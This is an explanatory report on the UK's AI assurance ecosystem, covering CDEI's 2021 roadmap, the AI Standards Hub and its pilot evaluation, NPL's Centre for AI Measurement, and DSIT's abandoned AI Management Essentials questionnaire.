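# The UK AI Standards Hub and the UK's AI assurance ecosystem

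## What is AI assurance, and what did the UK set out to build in 2021?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, or how well an organisation manages the AI it builds or uses. It is mainly for people who cannot check these things themselves. For example, an employer that buys an off-the-shelf tool for sifting job applications may not know what data the developer trained it on, how often it makes mistakes, or whether it marks down applicants from some groups, and the applicants know even less. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government unit then responsible for AI assurance, used this example in *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021). In December of that year, CDEI published a plan for a market in AI assurance. The government has pursued the idea since, and it also backs the AI Standards Hub, a programme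 that helps people find, use and influence the standards on which assurance can be based.

The developer of an AI system, or the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use), can check the system in-house or hire a firm independent of both, which is called third-party assurance. CDEI saw a role for in-house checks (banks have long had teams that test their financial models) but thought outsiders would often discount them, because a company selling a product has an interest in the result.

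CDEI borrowed its model of a full assurance job from accounting. The model has three parties: one responsible for the subject, a practitioner who examines it and a user who relies on the conclusion. They need an agreed subject, suitable criteria, enough relevant evidence and a stated conclusion. In most established industries, the criteria come from standards.

### From the standard to the accreditor

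Domestic smoke alarms show how the parts connect. The standard BS EN 14604 sets out what an alarm must do. The Kitemark, a quality mark owned by the British Standards Institution (BSI), tells shoppers that an alarm meets the standard, so they don't need to know anything about smoke detection. To get the mark, a manufacturer must pass an assessment. According to BSI's *Smoke alarms* guide, assessors check the factory's quality management as well as the product, to make sure that the factory will keep making alarms that meet the standard. Once the manufacturer has corrected any failings, the assessors recommend certification. BSI's public register lists one certificate for domestic smoke alarms against BS EN 14604 that runs from January 2025 to June 2027. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) in turn accredits BSI as a certification body, according to BSI's *Fire Products Brochure*.

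Conformity assessment is the general name for checking a product, process, person or organisation against stated requirements. Certification is an independent body's written confirmation that the requirements are met. Accreditation is confirmation that the certifier, tester or inspector is competent and impartial. The Department for Business and Trade's guidance *Accreditation* calls this "checking the checkers". UKAS, a not-for-profit company funded mostly by fees from the bodies it accredits, is the only national accreditation body that the government recognises. Firms can sell certification without being accredited, and some do. The department has noted certifiers' concern that the number of such firms is growing. A firm that falsely suggests it is accredited may be committing an offence.

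The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains the UK's primary measurement standards, the reference points that let laboratories compare their results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) owns NPL, according to NPL's *National Measurement System* page.

BSI is the UK's national standards body. It produces British Standards and represents the UK in the international organisations ISO and IEC, as the government guidance *The UK's National Quality Infrastructure* sets out. It also sells testing and certification, sometimes against standards it has published. BSI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the government, which is not legally binding, puts a "ring fence" between this commercial work and its standards work. BSI may spend government grants only on standards work, may not run that work to favour its commercial side at the expense of standards users, and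 must ensure that British Standards do not discriminate between rival assessors.

### What CDEI thought was wrong

AI had few of these arrangements in 2021. CDEI set out its diagnosis in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) and an extended version published the same day. It began by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. People may come to harm by trusting a system that does not deserve it, or lose the benefit of a good system because they distrust it. To get "justified trust", somebody has to evaluate the evidence reliably (CDEI called this the information problem) and then convey it to each audience in a usable form (the communication problem).

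Companies and start-ups were already selling AI assurance, but they shared little understanding of which topics to check, or against which standards. CDEI thought that existing AI "audits" were closer to advice, since without an agreed standard they leaned heavily on the auditor's own judgement. The audiences also wanted different things:

| Group | What it needs from assurance |
|---|---|
| Regulators | A way to test and confirm that AI systems in their field comply with their rules |
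| Executives who buy or deploy AI | Evidence from vendors that a system meets minimum standards, a view of the risks, and something to show boards and regulators |
| Developers | Clear standards and rules to build to, and a way to show that they have met them |
| Frontline users | Enough knowledge of a system's compliance and likely results to rely on it and explain it |
| Affected people | Enough knowledge of AI's part in decisions about them to exercise their rights |

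Some of these needs conflict. Developers tend to say that they supply a tool and the buyer is responsible for using it properly, while executives say the developer is responsible for making it work. In *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), CDEI observed that regulators had not yet given the guidance needed to settle this. It also worried that affected people might receive reassuring but uninformative explanations.

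### Fixed standards and open questions

*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (CDEI, 2021) divides the available methods into two groups. Compliance assurance compares a system, organisation or person with a set standard. It includes certification, compliance audits and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system satisfies a requirement). Risk assurance is an open-ended investigation of how a system works and what harm it might do. Its methods include impact assessments before deployment, red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's faults) and bias audits. In a bias audit of the recruitment tool, a tester might submit two equally qualified CVs, one under a white British-sounding name and the other under a South Asian one, and compare the results.

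In CDEI's view, compliance assurance needs an independent third party. Independence is optional for risk assurance, because an outsider can lend expertise but somebody inside the organisation still has to judge which risks matter. People used "audit" for both, which left buyers unsure what they were getting. CDEI wanted organisations to combine the two kinds of assurance. For example, a developer would look for bias with its own red teaming and impact assessments, and an external body would then test that work.

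Standards play different roles in compliance assurance and risk assurance. Compliance assurance requires unambiguous, measurable standards, and CDEI doubted that those then in preparation would be precise enough. In risk assurance, standards can provide a common vocabulary, much as data protection law has done for privacy, without determining the result of an assessment. The extended roadmap presented this distinction as a spectrum, with impact assessment at the uncertain end and formal verification at the measurable end. CDEI warned in the roadmap that certifying something without a standard could create false confidence.

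### The six priorities

The first item on the list was demand for assurance. Companies were buying it mainly to protect their reputations, so they concentrated on the topics that could damage those reputations. CDEI feared "ethics washing", in which a firm commissions only the checks that will make it look good. Organisations that build, buy or use AI were to identify the risks they were responsible for and insist on evidence about each. Regulators and professional bodies were to help by setting out the main concerns.

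CDEI imagined a market of large professional services firms and specialist start-ups, since no single assessor would combine data science, audit and risk management. Government, regulators and the private sector were to shape this market together. That left it rather unclear who would do what, although CDEI committed to publishing a guide to assurance techniques and bringing practitioners together.

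On standards the plan was much more specific. CDEI divided technical standards into four types:

- foundational standards, which fix terms
- process standards, which describe how an organisation should run things
- measurement standards, which define how to quantify something such as bias
- performance standards, which set a pass mark

CDEI asked standards bodies to start with process and measurement, because people disagree about pass marks and the right one varies with the use. The first standard was to cover AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42001, then in draft, became that standard. CDEI's precedent was early sustainability certification, which assessed farming practices because they are easier to observe than a farm's effect on the environment. AI process standards have the same weakness as the farming certificates,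 because good procedures are only indirect evidence of good results. For bias, CDEI wanted fewer, well-defined measures and would let each sector decide how much bias is acceptable. It would also advise the government teams piloting the AI Standards Hub.

The fourth priority was to build an AI assurance profession. Customers need a way to tell competent assessors from bad ones, and CDEI thought it too early to say whether to charter individuals, accredit firms or accredit particular schemes. It expected accrediting schemes to be the practical first step, because each scheme requires agreed standards in only one area. UKAS, the British Computer Society and the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales were to try out their existing models on AI, and CDEI promised to convene a forum for them.

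CDEI wanted regulators to turn their concerns about AI into requirements specific enough for an assessor to check. A few had begun, including the Information Commissioner's Office, which was developing an AI auditing framework, and the medicines regulator, which was revising its rules for AI in medical devices. CDEI wanted the others to do the same as AI came into use in their sectors.

Finally, CDEI wanted stronger links with independent researchers, and looked mainly to industry to be more open to them. It cited Joy Buolamwini's research at MIT, which uncovered racial and gender bias in AI services from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. Its model was cyber security, where firms have established ways for outsiders to report flaws and sometimes pay for the reports.

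### Why a market, and by when

Chris Philp, then minister for tech and the digital economy, described assurance in the roadmap's foreword as a "market-based complement to more formal regulation". CDEI's main argument was that regulators alone could not do enough checking, and that few people would believe developers who checked themselves. A market of independent assessors could handle routine good practice and leave regulators free for high-risk, contentious or novel cases. CDEI also thought that AI was too complex for detailed law to cover everything, and that assessors could use industry codes or voluntary standards for what the law did not cover.

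CDEI also hoped that AI assurance would grow into an industry as cyber security had. In 2019, cyber security firms in the UK had 43,000 full-time staff and added almost £4 billion to the economy. British firms could then sell AI assurance services abroad as other countries and the European Union brought in their own AI rules.

CDEI knew that established assurance systems can fail. It cited Volkswagen, which programmed cars to show false emissions figures in tests, and the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crash. The agencies are the more difficult example for a plan like CDEI's, because they were private assessors in a developed market. CDEI proposed continued scrutiny and a balance between the different roles. It made no proposal about who should pay the assessors, though much of the conflict of interest comes from that choice.

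The stated vision was "a thriving and effective AI assurance ecosystem within the next 5 years", which puts the deadline in December 2026. CDEI suggested that the industry could be worth "multiple billions", but it set no target for the number of assessors, certificates or accredited schemes, so whether the vision is achieved is a matter of judgement.

### Early objections

*Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap* (Barrance, Kazim and colleagues, 2022) criticised the comparison of AI assurance with accounting and cyber security, because both are mature fields with established rules and neither is as broad as AI. Standards take years to write, and newer technology may make them outdated before they reduce any harm. The paper argued that until certification is available, an assurance firm that vouches for a system in effect takes on the risk of its failure, and it called for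 a way to share that risk with the developer. It also noted that private companies had no duty to disclose how their algorithms work, which hampers outside research.

All the reviewers were affiliated with Holistic AI, an assurance company that CDEI had cited as an example in the roadmap, so they had a commercial stake in who carries the risk. But their point about speed is a good one. It applies most to technical tests of particular kinds of model, and less to management-system standards, which concern the organisation and should date more slowly. CDEI had already conceded much of their case on access, acknowledging in the extended roadmap that companies might refuse external audits for fear of losing trade secrets.

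CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022) examined barriers to AI assurance, drawing on ministerial roundtables, a symposium, interviews and a survey covering recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. Lack of knowledge and skills ranked as a high-priority barrier in all three sectors, and lack of demand did so in recruitment and vehicles. These rankings are rough because only 41 people answered the survey. Recruitment firms often assumed that their supplier had done the necessary checks. Vehicle companies complained that relevant standards did not exist, although one database listed more than 175. Participants across sectors also found standards expensive to adopt, hesitated to invest before they knew what future regulation would require, and wanted certification or accreditation to help them identify good assurance providers.

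The government responded mostly with information. CDEI pointed companies to an online course, existing guidance and the Hub's database of standards, and in *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) it announced a collection of case studies with the trade association techUK. The government was also preparing a white paper on regulation. These measures addressed the complaints about awareness but did little about the cost of standards, and they included no accreditation scheme for assurance providers.

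### From CDEI to DSIT

CDEI did not last the five years. It was part of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport when it wrote the roadmap, and moved to DSIT after DSIT was created in 2023. In February 2024 it was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (*The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2024). The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the new name had not changed its remit (*Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2025). DSIT split the unit up in January 2025. Its public-sector work went to the Government Digital Service, its research on public attitudes to a digital inclusion team, and its work on AI assurance to a new AI Opportunities Unit, according to the unit's last blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). In September 2025, DSIT published its own roadmap, on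 third-party assurance.

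## What does the AI Standards Hub do, and how does it serve the government's assurance policy?

The AI Standards Hub runs a website, training and events about AI standards. The government set it up to get more British organisations to use those standards and help write them. It supports assurance indirectly, because assessors need agreed criteria and the Hub helps people find standards that might provide them, or comment on drafts.

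### Origins, partners and funding

The Hub grew out of the National AI Strategy, the government's ten-year plan published in 2021. On 12 January 2022, a month after CDEI's roadmap appeared, ministers announced that the Alan Turing Institute would lead a pilot with support from BSI and NPL. The UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence* linked the Hub to the roadmap on the grounds that standards give organisations "a common basis for verifying AI". But most of the announcement was about British influence and economic growth. Chris Philp, the minister who wrote the roadmap's foreword, wanted the UK to "lead the world in developing AI standards".

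The pilot ran from October 2022 to March 2023. The sponsoring department (DCMS at first, then DSIT) set its strategic direction and contributed about £1.3 million, according to *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), which DSIT commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Information Labs.

The Turing, the national institute for data science and AI, coordinated the pilot and dealt with DSIT on behalf of the other partners. BSI contributed its knowledge of how standards are written and its seat in the international standards bodies. Its website hosts the draft standards that the Hub directs people to. NPL contributed expertise in measurement. UKAS, the accreditation body, has since become involved, though its status is a little ambiguous. In May 2026 the Hub's About page still defined the Hub as a partnership of three but described UKAS alongside them, and a UKAS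 manager joined in the partners' welcome at the Hub's 2026 summit.

### What the Hub offers

The Hub divides its work into four "pillars":

- an observatory, made up of a database of AI standards and libraries of related laws, strategies and research
- community events, workshops and online forums
- training, online and in person, in how to use standards and how to take part in writing them
- research on questions such as where standards are missing

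The Hub's best-known part is its database of standards, both published and in preparation, from standards bodies in the UK and abroad. By the end of the pilot it held 346 entries, some specific to AI and others more general standards on which AI systems rely.

The employer that bought a tool for sifting job applications, and now worries that it marks down some groups, could search the database for standards on bias. A published standard would give it terms and methods to raise with the vendor or write into its next contract. If a relevant draft was open for consultation, the employer could follow the link to BSI's website, read it and comment. Users clicked through to BSI's drafts 793 times during the pilot. The Hub also alerted its community to ten changes in the status of standards and recommended that people comment on four drafts.

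The employer could not learn from the search whether its own tool is biased, or how much bias is too much. Somebody would still have to test the tool, and the Hub does not offer testing. Its four pillars also do not include writing standards, certifying products or accrediting assessors. The overlap in membership can make this easy to miss, because BSI and UKAS do much of this work under their own names.

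### The 2023 evaluation

Taylor and colleagues judged the pilot on eight points. Five concerned its effects, such as awareness of standards and influence on policy, and three concerned how well the partners had run it. They drew on four main sources:

| Source | Who collected or wrote it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of people who had taken part in the Hub's activities | DSIT | 29 responses |
| Structured interviews with participants | DSIT | 16 people |
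| Questionnaire on the set-up and future of the Hub | Oxford Information Labs | DSIT and the three partners |
| Monitoring reports and other documents | The three partners | Not applicable |

Taylor and colleagues called the pilot "widely successful", and interviewees described the Hub as a trusted one-stop shop. Nearly 70% of survey respondents agreed that it was already helping the UK's AI community to engage with and influence standards. Two-thirds thought it was helping to give the UK an internationally recognised voice, and 82.4% considered it a good place to collaborate and share knowledge.

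These percentages come from only 29 responses, equivalent to 3.34% of the 869 accounts on the Hub's website. If everyone answered the question, "nearly 70%" would be 20 people. Some respondents evidently skipped questions, because 82.4% is 14 out of 17, and no other split among 29 or fewer respondents gives that figure. Taylor and colleagues urged caution about the percentages and noted that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply.

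The survey's main problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, is that it covered only people who use the Hub. It can show whether they like the Hub, but not how many companies have never heard of it. It also cannot show that the Hub changed anything, because there was no comparison with similar people who had not used it. Respondents may believe that the Hub helps the AI community influence standards even if no draft has changed as a result. Counts of new committee members, or of comments that altered a draft, would be stronger evidence. The 793 clicks come closer to this than the survey does, but they do not show that anyone submitted a comment. The evaluation also counted any step towards the Hub's long-term goals as positive, which was reasonable after six months but made a poor result unlikely.

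The usage figures are more solid, and they are respectable for a new organisation working on a specialist subject. The Hub held 13 events with 801 live attendees in total, its newsletter had 1,030 subscribers, and its website drew 15,100 visitors.

Participants' criticisms were mostly requests for more material for non-specialists, content for particular sectors such as healthcare and transport, practical advice on applying standards, and more guidance on how to help write them. The request for practical advice matters most for assurance, since a company can find the right standard and still not know how to meet it. Participants knew little about what the Hub had done abroad, although DSIT and the partners rated its international work highly. The partners wanted simpler monitoring and better strategic planning. The first of Taylor and colleagues' five recommendations was to plan for financial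 sustainability.

### From standards to assurance

The Hub mainly serves the 2021 roadmap's priority on standards. It can point out gaps and bring in participants who would otherwise stay away, such as small firms and civil society groups, but it has no power to tell standards bodies what to write. It has also published explanatory articles on topics such as conformity assessment.

The Hub's pilot had four goals: to inform the AI community, equip it to influence standards, establish a recognised British voice abroad, and promote standards that support governance and innovation. Assurance was not an explicit goal, but the Hub has since moved closer to it. Its first Global Summit, held in London on 17 and 18 March 2025, was about AI governance through standards. According to the AI Standards Hub's programme, assurance was one of several topics, and the speakers included Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe,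 DSIT's head of AI assurance.

The second summit, held in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, had assurance and measurement in its title. The AI Standards Hub organised it with the OECD, the UN human rights office, the non-profit Partnership on AI and two British programmes, The Data Lab and Responsible AI UK. The speakers came from standards bodies, governments, universities, assurance firms and Google DeepMind. In-person attendance was by invitation only, but the Hub streamed the sessions online. White reported in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that some speakers expected companies to turn to standards and assurance while laws such as the EU's AI Act were still taking shape.

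The most useful account of the discussions is *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* by Jacob Pratt of Partnership on AI, which ran a workshop on assurance there with NPL. It reports that assurance firms do most of their work before a system goes into use, and that customers request monitoring afterwards less than any other service. This is a serious gap for AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf and can fail in ways that a test before release would miss. ISO was still in the early stages of planning formal guidance on agents. Participants thought that standards for how to run an evaluation would stay useful for longer than rigid technical rules, much as CDEI had favoured process standards in 2021.

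The other big concern was low demand for assurance, which 52% of attendees polled at the workshop named as one of the biggest gaps. Pratt attributed this to unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of what outside assessors can offer or of the risks of new systems, and companies' reluctance to expose their technology. Asked how to raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency through registers of AI uses and incident reporting. The respondents were attending a workshop on assurance, and some of them sell it, so their support for laws that might bring in customers is unsurprising. Still, the 2021 plan had relied mainly on organisations choosing to ask for evidence, and the poll suggests that many in the field no longer expect that to be enough.

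On the afternoon of 17 March, DSIT followed the Hub's event with the first UK Digital Standards Summit, also in Glasgow. DSIT treated AI standards as one part of a broader policy on digital standards. The agenda on the AI Standards Hub's *UK Digital Standards Summit* page covered the role of standards in trade, national security and regulation, as well as technologies including semiconductors, quantum computing and telecommunications.

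### The Centre for AI Measurement

The Centre for AI Measurement is a separate body, which NPL runs under its own government contract. The Hub helps people find standards, whereas the Centre is meant to develop methods for testing AI systems, and some of those methods could later go into standards.

Suppose one vendor reports that its recruitment tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of applications, and a rival reports 92%. An employer cannot tell which tool is better without knowing which applications each vendor used, how much the result would vary with a different sample, and whether those applicants resemble its own. Crick (2026) made the point more generally in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, writing that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in the result and how far it applies elsewhere. NPL has long dealt with such questions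 for physical measurements.

The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT and runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract notice, sets four tasks:

- establish a centre of excellence to speed up the creation of new tools for testing AI
- research good practice and performance measures, especially for highly capable AI systems
- help companies develop and check new assurance products and services
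- share knowledge among assurance firms, measurement scientists and international partners

DSIT awarded the contract directly to NPL, without a competition, arguing that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative supplier. That is plausible for work on the science of measurement, since NPL is the national institute for it. The argument is weaker for supporting companies and sharing knowledge, which other organisations also do. The published performance targets look easy to meet, and NPL could meet them without any assessor adopting its methods. They include at least three research outputs a year and at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total, for a contract that averages about £2.6 million a year.

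In September 2026 the Centre opened a call for evidence to help decide which testing problems to tackle first. It closed on 9 October. According to Crick, the Centre wanted to hear from organisations that buy or use AI as well as from developers, assurance firms, researchers, regulators and standards bodies. The questionnaire covered what they could not test, what stopped them and where public support would help. It focused on technical methods and tools, and left governance mostly to others.

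NPL set the launch for 10 November 2026 at its Teddington site, seven months into the contract. The programme in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* included talks on measurement protocols (agreed procedures for running a test) and a discussion with industry about shared priorities.

The Centre is also the main product of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* put at £11 million. DSIT had planned to open the Fund to applications in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. The Centre's contract, excluding VAT, would use all but about £0.5 million of the Fund, so any open competition would have to be small unless the government added money. NPL promised guests at the November launch information about "future funding and support opportunities", so companies may still get some help through the Centre.

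### The Hub in late 2026

Several people who shaped the Hub have changed jobs. Florian Ostmann, who led the Turing's work on it, has moved to the London School of Economics. Ana Alania left the Turing's public policy programme for NPL, where she manages AI programmes. Stacie Hoffmann, who oversaw the Hub as DSIT's head of digital standards, now runs the Centre for AI Measurement. The Turing was still a partner at the Glasgow summit, but NPL has gained experienced staff and a large contract and may well become the stronger partner in practice.

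The Hub has also lost its government sponsor, DSIT. In July 2026, after Andy Burnham became prime minister, the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and divide its work among three departments, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, were to move to the Cabinet Office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet lists no new department for the Hub or for AI assurance policy.

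The expanded business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, is the most likely to take responsibility for assurance. NPL chose an official from the department, who leads on AI adoption across the economy, to give the government keynote at the Centre's launch. The Hub could go to a different department, because DSIT's digital standards team had overseen it while another team handled assurance.

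The Hub also now shares its role as a convener with more organisations. In June 2026 the government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). That month the AI Standards Hub's *Events* page listed no upcoming events, though this may have been a lull after the summit. NPL has a contract for the Centre until March 2030, but the Hub has lost its sponsoring department, which makes the evaluators' 2023 advice on financial sustainability more pressing.

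## What tools has the government offered organisations, and why did it drop AI Management Essentials?

Besides backing the Hub, the government has published a beginner's guide and a collection of case studies to help organisations check their AI. It also drafted a self-assessment questionnaire, AI Management Essentials (AIME), which it put out for consultation in November 2024 and later dropped.

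### Introduction to AI assurance

DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) is for readers who know nothing about the subject. It divides assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Measuring means collecting data on how a system behaves, along with documents about its design and management. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, where possible against benchmarks in standards or regulators' guidance. Organisations can communicate the results through an internal dashboard, a public report or, in the longer term, a certificate.

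For example, the employer with the bought-in recruitment tool could measure how often the tool passes applicants from different groups. It could then evaluate any gap against equality law and communicate the result to its board and to applicants.

DSIT described six techniques and gave a short scenario for each:

| Technique | What it can show | DSIT's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | What might go wrong, including for the organisation's reputation | An online education platform plans to personalise its videos |
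| Impact assessment | Likely wider effects, for example on equality or the environment | A waste company plans to sort rubbish with AI |
| Bias audit | Whether the data or the decisions are unfairly skewed | A company sifts job applicants with a model it built |
| Compliance audit | Whether the organisation follows its own policies and the law | A manufacturer prepares to sell abroad |
| Conformity assessment | Whether a product or system meets stated requirements | A technology company has its products certified |
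| Formal verification | Whether a system satisfies a precise requirement, often by mathematical proof | A bank updates a model that helps to assess mortgage applications |

DSIT advised organisations to combine techniques, and to use fewer of them where the risk is low.

In the bias audit scenario, the company had built the model itself, so it could give an outside auditor access to its data and systems. An employer that had bought the tool would need the vendor's cooperation to provide the same access. The auditor found that the model favoured applicants from a certain area, which matters because home addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor also helped the developers correct the model, which would make the auditor a less independent judge of the new version.

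DSIT's guide took the same position on standards as CDEI had in 2021: "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The rest of the guide is less strict. In its examples, an organisation can base an impact assessment on a privately owned framework or a toolkit, without using a standard. The guide added a fifth type of standard to CDEI's four, covering how the parts of a system connect and exchange data. It also showed which standards could support a bias audit, from defining bias to running the organisation's processes. It listed the same two ISO/IEC documents for measuring bias and for deciding how much is acceptable, and left open whether any bias is acceptable.

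DSIT promised to update the guide regularly, but by July 2026 its GOV.UK page showed no changes since publication. The guide's basic explanations are still sound, but it uses the AI Security Institute's old name, and its lists of standards and regulators' guidance tend to date quickly.

### The Portfolio of AI assurance techniques

CDEI launched the Portfolio, a searchable collection of case studies, with techUK in June 2023. CDEI's *From principles to practice* (2023) presented it as a response to the lack of knowledge and skills that CDEI had found in industry.

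For the first round, contributors filled in a form, techUK's *AI Assurance case studies*, stating which technique they had used, in what sector and at what stage of the system's life. They could write up to 200 words each on the method, their reasons for choosing it, its benefits and its limitations. CDEI then screened the answers for relevance to assurance and to the government's proposed principles for AI regulation, which cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Later contributors applied by email.

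Visitors to the search page, *AI assurance techniques*, can filter entries by type of AI, sector, business function, regulatory principle, technique and type of approach (technical, procedural or educational). The list of techniques is longer than the one in DSIT's guide and includes data assurance and warranties.

One entry comes from the assurance firm Resaro, which a government agency in Singapore hired to audit a writing tool for teachers. The tool uses a large language model to draft testimonials that students submit with university and scholarship applications. The agency wanted to know before release whether the drafts treated students differently depending on their gender or race.

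Resaro made up a representative set of student profiles, varying their grades, activities, personal qualities, gender and race, and had the tool write testimonials for them. Resaro then scored each testimonial for emotional tone and formality, and sorted the adjectives into seven categories linked to gender stereotypes, such as leadership, independence and concern for others. Finally, it ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. If a girl's testimonial used fewer leadership words than that of a boy with the same record, the regression could show whether the difference was part of a pattern or due to chance.

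The audit also found that the tool invented facts in a small proportion of testimonials and sometimes got the local context wrong. Resaro reports that changes to the product dealt with both problems. It acknowledges that real teachers may use the tool differently from its test prompts, and that a change in the underlying model would require a new audit.

The entry is a useful example for a company planning a similar test, but it is much weaker as evidence about the tool because it does not state whether the testimonials differed by gender or race, or how large a difference Resaro would have counted as meaningful. It also names no standard, so under DSIT's rule the audit would count as advice.

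Inclusion in the Portfolio does not mean that the government has checked the quality of the work. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* states that a case study is not an endorsement of the technique or the organisation. On its form, techUK mentioned only a check for relevance and did not request test results or independent confirmation. Many contributors sell the technique they describe, so a buyer should treat the entries as examples of what is on offer and ask for evidence separately.

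The Portfolio is still online, but it seems to have stopped growing. CDEI had planned a second round for September 2023, according to Scott's *Introducing CDEI's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*. The OECD's catalogue includes a copy of the Resaro case, *Resaro's Bias Audit* (2024), dated October 2024. GOV.UK's *Document type* page listed 75 entries in both June and late November 2026. Someone does maintain the website, since its search page changed in April 2026.

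### What AI Management Essentials asked

DSIT's *AI Management Essentials* (AIME) was supposed to show organisations how well they manage the AI they build or use, which the guide and the Portfolio leave them to work out for themselves. The 2024 consultation draft was a questionnaire that any organisation could use, but DSIT wrote it mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms that lacked the time or knowledge to study the existing frameworks.

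DSIT condensed three of these: ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems; the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; and the EU's AI Act. It turned the themes common to all three into questions. It then tried a prototype in three pilots with companies and discussed it in three workshops, one for small firms. Completing AIME would not have earned a certificate or shown compliance with any of the frameworks.

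The draft had ten groups of questions:

| Area | Groups of questions |
|---|---|
| Internal processes | AI system record, AI policy, fairness |
| Managing risks | Impact assessment, risk assessment, data management, bias mitigation, data protection |
| Communication | Issue reporting, communication with third parties |

Most questions had the answer options yes and no, or "all", "some" and "none". One asked whether the organisation had decided in advance what would make it stop developing or using an AI system. Another asked whether it responded promptly when people raised concerns, and suggested 72 hours as a rule of thumb, based on the legal deadline for reporting data breaches.

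AIME assessed how an organisation managed its AI, not the AI products themselves. The employer with the recruitment tool could have kept a record of its AI systems, written a policy, named the people responsible and done well on most of the questionnaire while the tool continued to mark down some applicants.

The draft's questions on bias also worked badly for that employer. Buyers had to say whether they had records of all the data used to train their bought-in systems, and few buyers of an off-the-shelf product would. Those who answered "none" skipped the next question, on whether they had made appropriate checks on that data, for example by requesting the developer's bias audits. An employer can request an audit without having any training records, so the buyers who knew least missed a question about one of the most useful steps they could take.

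DSIT planned to turn the questionnaire into an interactive decision tree, loosely based on the readiness tool for Cyber Essentials, the government's cyber security certification scheme. Users would see one question at a time, and their answers would determine the next one. The finished tool would also rate each section and recommend improvements, but DSIT had not yet developed these features, so it consulted only on the questions.

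The most ambitious idea, which DSIT was considering, was to require companies that supply the government with AI to complete AIME and demonstrate basic good management. This requirement would have given suppliers a commercial reason to produce evidence, whereas the 2021 roadmap had relied on voluntary demand.

### What the consultation found

The consultation ran from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025 and drew 65 responses. According to DSIT's consultation page, *AI Management Essentials tool*, they came from businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, academics and legal services. DSIT's *Government response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials* (2025) is dated December 2025 on its cover, but the department did not publish it on GOV.UK until 6 February 2026, more than a year after the consultation closed.

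DSIT reported that the "vast majority" of respondents thought AIME valuable and its structure sensible, and that an "overwhelming majority" liked the decision tree. It gave no numbers for these majorities and did not separate small firms, AIME's main audience, from the rest. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 65 respondents were small firms, or whether those firms were as enthusiastic as the trade associations and professional bodies.

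Respondents found some of the language too technical and some questions too subjective for people without AI expertise. Many said that one questionnaire could not suit organisations of every size and role, since a firm that only uses AI cannot answer questions about developing it, and suggested separate routes through the tool. Users of bought-in AI pointed out that they often cannot see a vendor's training data or internal processes, which made the questions on bias and the origin of data hard to answer.

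Respondents disagreed about whether AIME would burden small firms. Some found it straightforward, while others thought small firms lacked the time, money and staff to complete it, let alone introduce the practices needed to score well. Respondents also wanted more on monitoring systems after release and on training staff. Some called the data protection questions redundant, while others asked for more of them.

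Most respondents agreed that a purchasing requirement would be a strong incentive to manage AI well. Most also thought it could harm competition, because large suppliers would find the paperwork easier. They proposed introducing the requirement gradually and making it lighter for small firms or low-value contracts. They noted that someone would have to audit the answers, since suppliers would be assessing themselves.

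### Why DSIT dropped it

DSIT decided not to publish AIME, and therefore not to require it from government suppliers. DSIT accepted in the web version of the response, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), that AIME's scope was too broad. Instead, it planned narrower guidance on the basic governance that small and medium-sized firms need when they deploy AI. It also pointed to existing help with adopting AI, such as the government-funded BridgeAI programme.

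The feedback supports DSIT's account of the tool's problems more than its decision to drop the tool. Respondents did say that a single questionnaire could not serve everyone, but they suggested adding routes for different users, and the decision tree DSIT had already planned was well suited to that. They also asked for practical recommendations, which DSIT had always meant to include. Plain language and worked examples would have answered other complaints. DSIT may have judged that building and maintaining several versions would cost too much, which would be a reasonable concern, but it did not say so in its response.

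Focusing on firms that deploy AI removes the questions that only developers can answer, but it does not solve the problem of bought-in systems, which mostly affects deployers. A small firm can learn from guidance what to ask its vendor, but the vendor can still refuse to answer.

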